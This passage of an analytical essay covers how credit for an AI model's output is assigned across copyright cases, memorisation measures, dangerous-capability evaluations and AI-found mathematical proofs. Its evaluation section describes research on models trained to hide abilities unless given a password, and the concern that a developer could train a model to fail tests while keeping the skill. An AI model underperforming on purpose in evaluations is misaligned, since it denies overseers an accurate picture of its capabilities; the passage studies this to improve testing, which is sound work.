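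The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026) summarised his tests in *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси*. An answer that only retells an article's facts differs from one that recognisably reproduces the article's form, so that the user no longer needs the original. A provider generally infringes the right to make the article available if the article's form is *systematically* recognisable in answers to relevant queries. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it did not take adequate steps to prevent that use.

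These tests assume that users ask about the news in the normal way. "Systematically" also requires something like the success rate in Jaster's theory of ability, so one recitation after thousands of attempts would presumably not be enough.

With retrieval, the user writes only part of the prompt. The user types a short question, and Google's system adds an article to the input before Gemini answers. If Gemini then repeats the article, it is copying from its prompt. The output shows that the product can find and restate an article, but not that the model had stored it.

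### Liability without ability

These decisions don't settle whose ability produced the output, because courts can hold a company liable without deciding that. Suppose one company runs a model it trained, and another runs an identical copy it downloaded. The two copies have the same narrow abilities. But the Munich court relied on the fact that OpenAI's companies had selected the lyrics and trained the models, which would not be true of the second company. The radio recorder is the reverse case, because the machine does the copying but the law holds its user responsible.

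The watermarks show even more clearly that the two questions are separate. Someone who asks for a news photograph doesn't want Getty's name across it, so Stability was liable for a defect, rather than for a success at anything it or the user was trying to do.

OpenAI invoked the exception for quotations, which requires a purpose such as defending an opinion or engaging with the work. LG München I held that models cannot pursue such a purpose, which implies that a model cannot quote a song even if it can recite it perfectly.

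The same evidence can still bear on both questions. If a model answers a plain question with a whole chorus, that is a reason both to hold the operator liable and to think that the words came from the model.

### The length of the text and the length of the prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed a measure of where a text came from in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). They call it the adversarial compression ratio:

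ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text

If the shortest prompt that produces a 40-token text has eight tokens, the ratio of text length to prompt length is 40 ÷ 8 = 5. If the shortest prompt has 60 tokens, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.67. Under this definition, a text counts as memorised when the ratio is above 1.

A prompter can always try writing "Repeat this:" followed by the text. The prompter has then supplied the whole text, and the ratio of text length to prompt length is just below 1. An eight-token prompt is too short to spell out a 40-token text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁸ possible eight-token prompts and 50,000⁴⁰ possible 40-token texts, so prompts that short can produce at most one in 50,000³² of the texts, or one in about 10¹⁵⁰. If a particular song is among them, the model has probably stored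 something about it.

The Munich evidence allows a rough comparison, counting German words instead of tokens and treating each prompt as if it were the shortest:

| Text | Prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chorus of "36 Grad" (25 words) | GEMA's question (7 words) | 3.6 |
| The same chorus | The question plus the agents' note (30 words) | 0.83 |
| Lines from two choruses (13 words) | OpenAI's riddle (about 180 words) | 0.07 |

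The second row shows why the definition requires the *shortest* prompt. The agents' note contains none of the lyrics and would be the same for any song, but it makes the prompt longer than the chorus. If the question alone elicits the chorus, the ratio is at least 3.6.

To find the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text, Schwarzschild and colleagues used a program that swaps tokens in and out of a prompt, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. The program can miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio of text length to prompt length is a lower limit. In their tests on open models, many famous quotations had ratios above 1, while random strings and news published after training did not. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It no longer completed passages when asked in the usual way, but short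 prompts could still make it produce much of the text.

This measure uses an optimizing program with full access to the model's parameters as its reference prompter. The program's best prompt may be a string of fragments that no person would type, so a high ratio doesn't show that the public can obtain the text. Outsiders can't run the search on a closed model such as GPT-4o. The prompt must consist of ordinary tokens, because a trained input vector would make the token count meaningless.

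The measure has other weaknesses. It requires an exact match, so a single changed comma counts as a failure, although a court would still recognise the song. It can also misclassify skill as memory. "Count from 1 to 500" is a short prompt with a long output, but a model that can count can produce the list without having memorised it.

Even ordinary prose is more predictable than the calculation with 50,000 tokens suggests. If each token of a new text takes about three bits to specify with a good model, 40 tokens take 120 bits. One prompt token can carry log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so eight can carry about 125. In principle, some unseen texts could therefore have a ratio of 40/8 = 5. The threshold of 1 works because searches don't find such prompts in practice.

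Morris and colleagues addressed the problem of predictable text in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits ≈ bits the reference model needs for the text − bits needed with the tested model's help

If a reference model needs 120 bits to encode a verse and the tested model needs five, the tested model has memorised about 115 bits. Both models need very few bits to encode a list of consecutive numbers, so the difference is close to zero. The result depends on the reference model, which may also have seen the song.

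Another approach, which Hayes and colleagues set out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2025), takes account of repeated attempts. If a prompt brings out a text with probability *q* each time, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 attempts and 95 per cent in 299. Each side in the dispute over the Times's many attempts can make its position definite by stating how many attempts it considers reasonable.

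Cooper and colleagues applied the same approach to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. For about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B would produce the exact continuation at least half the time. With these prompts, the compression ratio is 50 ÷ 50 = 1, too low for the passages to count as memorised. But if a model that had never seen a passage predicted it at three bits per token, it would produce the 50 tokens with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵.

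## Safety evaluations that must assume a prompter

Developers usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, before release, when there are no users' prompts to examine. Unlike a court, which judges prompts that somebody has already typed, they have to guess who might misuse the model and what those users would type.

A safety evaluation that assumes the wrong prompter can underestimate or overestimate the risk. Suppose a model would complete a harmful task in 2 per cent of attempts for a beginner, 30 per cent for a trained professional and 70 per cent for the developer's own research team. If professionals are the most likely misusers, a test with beginners' prompts would miss most of the risk. A test by the research team would make the risk look more than twice as high as it is, because the team can make thousands of attempts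 and knows how the company trained the model.

An expert tester can also exaggerate the risk by writing the hardest steps into the prompt. The model then has only the easy steps left to do, and nobody who lacks the tester's expertise could write the same prompt. In the extreme case, the prompt states the answer, as in "Output 57".

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks to the public. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers them a way to show that they comply, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise to test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". At a minimum, they must match two groups:

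- the elicitation skills of the people who would misuse the model in the risk scenario under study, and
- the expected use of the model, including the tools and supporting software that products built on it would have.

The reference prompters fall into two groups, one hostile and one ordinary. The company writes the risk scenario, so it also decides how skilled the hostile group is.

The chapter describes the testers in more detail than the people who might misuse the model. Testers should have a PhD, comparable experience or three years of work in a relevant field. They should get at least 20 working days for most tests, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter's most exact description of an attacker is of hackers who might break into the company, whom it compares to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no comparably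 exact description of someone who only types prompts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

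That wording limits who can write the test prompts. If a world-leading specialist writes them, she may supply the expertise that the imagined team lacks, in which case a success doesn't show that the model can replace her. Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks AI is changing too fast.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into tiers by risk. For biological and chemical risks, a model is in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It is in the top tier if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment. The top cyber tier includes a model that can plan and carry out new kinds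 of attack when someone gives it only a general goal.

The tiers therefore mix claims about users with claims about models. The claim that a novice can do a task with the model is about the novice and the model together. If the claim is that the model can do the task without human intervention, the prompter has almost nothing to contribute, so it hardly matters whose prompt the tester uses.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the corresponding misuser as an actor with low to medium resources. The table shows what each company or code assumes. A dash marks anything the rule or threshold does not specify.

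| Rule or threshold | Skill | Budget | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*: misusers | Set by the risk scenario | – | – | – |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*: testers | PhD, equivalent or three years' work | "Adequate" computing, staff and engineering | Version with the fewest safeguards | At least 20 working days for most tests |
| Anthropic: known weapons | Basic technical background | – | The product or stolen parameters | – |
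| Anthropic: new weapons | Recent PhDs from top programmes | Millions of dollars | The product or stolen parameters | – |
| OpenAI: known biological or chemical threats | Basic relevant background | – | – | – |
| OpenAI: new biological or chemical threats | Expert, or no human involvement | – | Tools and equipment, if no human is involved | – |
| Google DeepMind: weapons of mass destruction | – | Low to medium | – | – |

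The threshold's wording leaves testers a lot of discretion. A science graduate has a "basic technical background" whether they spend an afternoon or six months with the model, but in six months they can try hundreds of prompts and learn from the results. Two companies could therefore apply the same threshold to the same model and reach different answers because one assumed an afternoon of prompting and the other assumed months.

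Scoring rules can also contain an assumption about the prompter. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight companies, including Google DeepMind, with the Code's requirements on elicitation. It records the use of "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of single attempts would pass about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). That figure applies to a misuser who can tell which of five answers is correct, but someone who can't, like many participants in the Oxford medical trial, may do little better than 20 per cent.

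### Looking for the strongest prompt

Once evaluators have chosen a misuser to imitate, they must find out what that person could get from the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute set out its approach in 2025 in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers try prompts that break a task into parts, give the model tools such as a command line, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computation would.

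Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute acknowledges that part of this work is a craft whose norms are still evolving.

The institute also distinguishes three things a malicious user may have or lack: the technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers, and computing power. Labels such as "novice" and "expert" don't separate them. A chemist who has never programmed and a programmer who knows no chemistry are both experts in something, but they would write very different prompts and make different mistakes with the replies.

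A search can also fool the searcher, since the best of many useless prompts will look good on the questions used to choose it. Detailed advice on avoiding this comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, among them the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

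1. An exploratory set of two to five questions, for seeing how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, for improving the prompts by hand or with an optimizing program.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which the evaluators use only for the final result.

With 100 questions, that might mean three, 75 and 22. If the model fails all 22 questions in the evaluation set, its true success rate on such questions could still be almost 13 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 22 about 5 per cent of the time (0.873²² ≈ 0.05). That leaves a lot of doubt if the task is dangerous. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb. It says the absolute number of exploratory or tuning questions usually matters more, so evaluators with many questions can reserve a larger share for the final test.

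The network also points out that elicitation can have goals other than the highest possible score. An evaluator who wants to know how a customer-service model will perform should imitate its customers. Elicitation is still necessary, for instance to find out whether a badly formatted prompt is causing failures that customers would never see.

### Which failures to repair

A model can fail because of problems that someone misusing it would quickly fix. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems, divides failures into three kinds and treats each differently.

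| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The test software cuts off part of the instructions | Repairs it, even in the final test, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, but accepts it in the final test |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of room | May choose either treatment |

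METR's distinction between spurious and real failures also applies to missing knowledge. If the model fails because it doesn't know the date or how its tools work, adding the same text to every prompt would help, so the failure is spurious. The failure is real if each task would need its own hint. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between a general method and a hint fitted to the item. METR's evaluators can therefore give general help in the final test without doing the model's work for it.

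METR also considers a model's bad habits spurious if an attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct them without expertise in the subject. Examples include giving up early or leaving part of the task to someone else. In effect, METR assumes a prompter who is careful and persistent but not a specialist.

METR gives two reasons for assuming at least that much. Many users of a popular model will try many approaches, and one of them may work. A developer could also train a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying skill, and active elicitation makes this harder to conceal. If someone might steal the model or its developer might publish it, METR also includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and therefore its narrow abilities. A success after fine-tuning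 shows what a misuser could make the model able to do, which is more than any prompter could get from the model as it stands.

### When to stop looking

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts of varying quality, then another 100 from the same source. The best of the 200 is equally likely to be in either half. Doubling the number of prompts therefore gives an even chance of finding a better one, however many the evaluator has already tried. The improvements usually get smaller, but the search has no natural stopping point.

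METR bases its stopping rule on the causes of failure instead. Evaluators work on the development tasks until they have dealt with all spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the top five. They then run the final test and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

This promise is limited because, as METR notes, the evaluators don't have to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. METR suggests having a second team try to beat the result. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

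*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested methods for drawing out abilities that researchers had hidden in language models. The researchers trained the models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew what each model could do. Prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, with models trained to hide the ability more thoroughly, only fine-tuning recovered it. An evaluator who relied on prompts for that task would have wrongly reported that the models lacked the ability. But because the researchers hid these abilities deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models have abilities that prompts fail to reach.

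### Novices in a laboratory

A test by experts can't show what beginners would achieve with a model, because beginners ask different questions and make different use of the answers. Uplift studies measure this directly by comparing people who have access to AI with people who have only what was available before:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, run between June and August 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups were given the same series of biology tasks, but one could use language models and the other had only the internet.

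About four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

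The 95 per cent interval for the uplift in completing the series runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. An 80 per cent chance would require around 320 people in each group. The trial is therefore good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in the time allowed, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

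Random assignment partly answers the complaint by Voudouris and colleagues that uplift tests may reflect the human group more than the AI. It tends to balance skill and motivation between the groups, so the uplift is an effect of giving people the model. But different kinds of people might gain more or less from the same model.

The low completion rates don't show that the models gave bad advice. A novice has to get through at least three stages:

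P(success) = P(useful advice) × P(uses it correctly | useful advice) × P(carries out the work | uses it correctly)

If the three probabilities were 80, 50 and 20 per cent, only 8 per cent of novices would succeed (ignoring those who succeed without advice). An expert who questions the same model might get useful advice 95 per cent of the time. Her result would be evidence that the model can give good advice when someone asks well, while the novice trial would be evidence that novices can seldom do the whole job with it. A safety threshold about novices needs evidence from the novice trial, but a threshold about experts or about a model acting without human help can't rely on that evidence.

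The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Suppose novices succeed 5 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 15 per cent with those now available to everyone, and 18 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 13 points against the old tools but only three against the current ones. If the baseline moved every year, each new model might show little uplift while the total risk kept growing. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids this problem for its middle tier, as does Anthropic's suggestion of 2023 for its higher threshold. But a trial's control group can't easily go back to 2021, because people remember what they have learned since and the internet has changed.

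### The average prompter and the worst

Voudouris and colleagues also object to elicitation itself. They write that it samples behaviour "in a tiny, adversarially selected region of contextual space", meaning the few prompts that somebody chose because they might cause trouble. Such a test can't show whether a system does something only under contrived provocation or across many situations. Their objection is mainly to tests of what a system *tends* to do, but it also applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a success rate from 50 hand-picked prompts is no guide to the success rate with prompts in general.

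Safety tests are usually meant to assess risk rather than describe typical performance. Suppose a model has a million users, and 100 of them know a prompt that completes a harmful task half the time, and nobody else ever succeeds. The average success rate is only 0.005 per cent, but we should still expect 50 people to succeed. Anyone who wants to prevent the harm needs to know about those 100 users, even though they are unrepresentative. The International Network therefore suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

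The worst case still has to be realistic. A misuser's prompt could contain the complete solution, but someone who already had the solution would hardly need the model. The relevant bound is the highest success rate that any plausible prompter could achieve using only what they would plausibly know. The resources in the table matter because they determine which prompters to consider.

The reply works best when the search succeeds. If a tester with a misuser's resources gets a model to complete the task even occasionally, the claim that no such person can do it is false, however few prompts the tester explored. The objection still applies when the search fails. After 300 straight failures, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of *similar* prompts would succeed. Applying this result to misusers assumes that they would draw prompts from the same pool, but they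 would deliberately look outside it for better ones.

OpenAI makes some allowance for this. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may eventually achieve, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show otherwise. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that, after internal tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Such caution makes sense when missing a danger would do much more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. If it would do 100 times as much harm, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent.

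But the tests would be pointless if evaluators treated every doubt as a danger. The method that Voudouris and colleagues propose for measuring dispositions can help. An evaluator could vary the prompter's subject knowledge, number of attempts and tools. If success rose from 1 per cent with ten attempts to 2 per cent with a thousand, a somewhat more persistent misuser would be little cause for concern. If it rose from 1 to 40 per cent, the evaluator would need a strong reason for setting the limit at a thousand attempts. For tasks too dangerous to test directly, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers do when they estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Nobody yet knows how reliable such extrapolation is for language models.

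### When skilled prompts spread

A realistic misuser may have better prompts than one a year earlier, even if the model stays the same. Misusers can copy a good prompt in seconds, even if it took an expert weeks or an optimizing program thousands of trials to find it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Ten know a prompt that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 1 per cent of the time. About 14 people will succeed (10 × 0.4 + 990 × 0.01). If someone publishes the prompt and half of the 1,000 use it, about 205 will succeed, even though the model's parameters and the best known prompt have not changed. An evaluator who had used the best prompt from the start would not need to revise the result, but the estimate of one who had imitated a typical misuser would now be far too low.

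Sometimes the best known prompt also improves. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have many times brought out unnoticed abilities in a model, sometimes long after its release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) therefore recommends retesting a model when advances by outsiders let users get more out of it. The EU's requirement of "state-of-the-art" elicitation has a similar effect, because a search that met the standard one year may fall short of it the next.

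Copying a prompt passes on some skills better than others. A general method works for anyone who pastes it in, but a published prompt that depends on hints fitted to one problem won't spread the ability very far. The ability to judge the answers is even harder to copy, and no prompt can give a novice practical laboratory skill. Elicitation technique therefore spreads fastest of the three resources that the AI Security Institute lists. Subject knowledge spreads more slowly, unless a model starts to supply it by asking the user the right questions and checking the results.

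Software can also apply a prompting technique without the user knowing. A product that rewrites each request before passing it to the model gives beginners and experts the same help. Testers who enter a beginner's words directly into the bare model are then no longer simulating a beginner using that product, because the product would rewrite those words first.

Evaluators can try to allow for this in advance. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast what later models will do, since a strong set-up on a current model may perform about as well as a simple one on a future model. METR has evaluators add a safety margin for further elicitation and state that they think it is large enough. It also proposes measuring what people later achieve and comparing that with the forecast, which would show over time whether the margins had been too small.

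## Mathematical proofs with and without an expert's guidance

When a model solves an open mathematical problem, the prompt can't have contained the solution, because nobody had one. An expert can still suggest a method or point out which half-finished idea to pursue. Two results from late 2026 differ in how much of this help the models had. In October, Anthropic released a fast algorithm for a logic problem, the core of which an internal Claude model had found without human input. In December, Google DeepMind released a proof in number theory by a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

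### An algorithm that nobody suggested

The logic problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of conditions, each on three variables, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, which is called the exponential time hypothesis.

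Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. 2^o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were √n, 100 variables would take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. The algorithm also counts how many combinations make the formula true, which is a harder problem.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) that, according to the paper, Claude found the core algorithm with no human intervention. This is a strong claim about the central idea, but it leaves open who chose the problem. Somebody must at least have started the model and given it computing time.

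### A proof that its guide had to study

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. This isn't true in some larger number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians use a finite set of elements, called the class group, to measure how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system.

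The DeepMind result concerns the elements of a class group for which five copies add up to zero. Zero is always one of them. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of such elements averages exactly 2 over all the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. For example, the average would be 2 if a quarter of the systems had five such elements and the rest had one (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2).

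Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the matching statement for three copies in 1971. For five, nobody had even proved that the average stays below some fixed limit. DeepMind's agents run in a program called Cogentic, on an unreleased version of Gemini 4. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes their progress in this order:

1. Cogentic proved that the average grows very slowly at most, which improved on a bound that had stood for 26 years.
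2. It proved that the average stays below a fixed limit.
3. The research team pressed it to find the exact value, and it proved that the average is greater than 1.
4. It proved that the average is exactly 2.

The main idea was to replace the condition 5x = 0 with two shorter ones:

2x = y and 2y = −x

Together they give 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. Each shorter condition links only three terms, so the problem resembles the one Davenport and Heilbronn solved. Cogentic then used ergodic theory, from a different part of mathematics, to show that the remaining errors vanish.

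Pagano worked out the idea behind Cogentic's proof only after the proof was complete. He turned the idea into a method for any odd prime and gave the method back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the results in a second paper. Another DeepMind system, Aletheia2, used the same idea to improve the bound for seven copies.

This order of events makes "guidance" a misleading word for the first theorem. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind credits Cogentic with both the initial discovery and the later advances "under Pagano's guidance", which could easily suggest that Pagano showed the agents how to prove the theorem. He and his colleagues seem to have supplied mainly the goal. He supplied a method only for the later results, and he had extracted it from Cogentic's own proof. VentureBeat's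 *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) holds that human researchers still set the agenda and "supply the initial strategies". They may have set the agenda here, but they did not supply the initial strategies.

| | Cohen–Lenstra, five copies | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Cohen and Lenstra, 1984 | Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999 |
| Who gave it to the system | Unclear | Unclear |
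| Who chose the approach | Cogentic | Claude, for the core algorithm |
| Who chose the intermediate steps | Cogentic, except that the team asked for the exact value | Claude, for the core algorithm |
| Who decided when to stop | The team, at least once | Unclear |
| What the prompts contained | A request for the exact value; the rest is unclear | Unclear |

The request for the exact value revealed very little, since Cohen and Lenstra had published their prediction 42 years earlier. But it may have kept the project from ending with a weaker theorem.

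AI models also translated both results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The check shows that the theorems are true, but it would have given the same result if Pagano had thought of every step himself, so evidence about who found the proofs has to come from the prompts, the logs and the people involved.

### Levels of autonomy and interaction cards

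DeepMind researchers had already proposed a way to record such evidence. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, the predecessor of Aletheia2, and sort its results by who did the mathematics:

- **Level H:** people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor.
- **Level C:** people and AI both contributed something essential.
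- **Level A:** the AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention".

A second scale, from 0 to 4, rates the importance of the result. Level 2 covers anything publishable in a respectable research journal, level 3 covers advances that belong in one of the five leading journals, and level 4 covers the landmark results of a generation.

Feng and colleagues also propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists in order what each side did and links to the raw prompts and outputs. One card concerns eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. It has three human entries, each asking for the constants of another family, and Aletheia answers each with a fully correct solution. They rate this result A2. Another card concerns an inequality about networks. The people asked the question, Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and the people worked out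 the details and found simpler proofs for some of them. They rate this result C2. They had given other models the same prompt, and only Aletheia's answer was useful, so the prompt alone can't explain the success.

By these standards, the 3-SAT algorithm's core is level A. The paper as a whole probably is too, because its record on the Hexagon repository has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The Cohen–Lenstra theorem also seems to be level A, because asking Cogentic for the exact value is much like asking Aletheia for the next family of constants, which did not lower the rating in that case. The second DeepMind paper fits level C better because it started from Pagano's general method. Both main results seem to be at least level 3 in importance, and the refutation could well be level 4 because hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. But Feng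 and colleagues insist that only experts in the field can judge importance.

The scale's weak point is the word "essential". If Cogentic would have stopped once it had a fixed limit, the team's request was essential to the theorem, even though the request contained no mathematics. The scale rates only mathematical content, so it leaves out contributions like this.

It also ignores the choice of problem, which can take skill. In December 2025, the DeepMind team gave Aletheia 700 problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and the mathematicians who checked them reached a verdict on 200. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but 50 relied on a reading that Erdős had not intended, which often made the problem trivial. The other 13, or 1.9 per cent of the original 700, answered the intended question, and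 some of those pointed to solutions already in print. Feng and colleagues write that a good intuition for what the system can do may be important for finding the successes. Current models are far stronger, but readers still can't learn much about a model's success rate from an impressive proof unless the developer also reports how many other problems it tried.

Feng and colleagues removed most of the prompter's influence in another test. They used FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. The team pasted the problem statements unchanged into Aletheia and ran it twice, with a different base model each time. According to most of the experts who judged the answers, one run solved four problems and the other five, and together they solved six. Anyone could have supplied those prompts by copying the problems, so on the relative view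 it hardly matters whose prompts count as the reference. OpenAI also submitted solutions to FirstProof, but they are much weaker evidence about its model because it used human guidance that it did not describe.

### Whose name goes on the paper

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should be named as the author of such results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists the company as the author of its mathematics papers, while Anthropic lists Claude. The 3-SAT paper names Claude as its only author, but its Hexagon record names Anthropic as the author to cite.

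Feng and colleagues agree with the declaration. They argue that an author must answer for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work, and that only a human can do so. Tony Feng is therefore the only listed author of the eigenweights paper, although Aletheia generated all of its mathematical content.

Accountability is a good reason for a human to sign a paper, but a signature given for that reason is no evidence that the signer found the proof. Listing Claude as the author is more informative about where the central idea came from, but it leaves out whoever set the task and built the tools. As in the philosophical debate on credit, attributing a success to someone, praising them for it and holding them answerable for it are different things, and one name on a paper can't serve all three purposes.

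The declaration also recognizes contributors other than the model and its prompter, stating that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Models learn from published mathematics and often can't identify which papers an idea came from. Four of Aletheia's 13 Erdős solutions were for problems that someone had already solved in print. There was no sign in the logs that Aletheia had looked those solutions up, but it might have absorbed them in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". This reliance on other people's work is a serious objection to giving the model sole credit, but a weaker objection to saying that the model has the ability, since human mathematicians also learned most of what they know from other people.

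Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. He begins by disclosing that he used a model to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography. Readers of the 3-SAT paper need the opposite, a list of what the people did.

### When the model writes the next prompt

Few of the prompts behind the Cohen–Lenstra proof can have come from Pagano. In each round, a coordinating agent in Cogentic divides the problem into several directions and sends each to a separate prover. One group of reviewers then looks for mistakes in each draft, and another compares the drafts for shared errors. Reviewers must assume that every step is wrong until someone proves it. If a draft fails, Cogentic permanently records the dead ends and any intermediate results that survive a second check.

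Engineers wrote these rules, one of which forbids the coordinating agent to have mathematical opinions, so it may not guess the answer or favour an approach. People therefore supplied a general research method, the same for every problem, and the agents supplied the mathematics. Among the grades of help a prompt can give, the rules count as a method rather than a hint fitted to the problem.

Anthropic describes a project in which Claude had more freedom, working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds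 of small programs. Claude found a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis.

This is unusually good evidence about the model because Sumner lacked the expertise to put a useful idea into a prompt without noticing, as a specialist might. He did supply persistence, but METR's testers assume that a careful user without special knowledge can provide that. A simple program could have sent the same message whenever Claude stopped without a result.

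A person could not write every prompt for a long project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude translated the proof of that theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day. A researcher chose the task, and mathematicians had published the proof decades earlier, but Claude decided how to break the proof into pieces that a computer could check.

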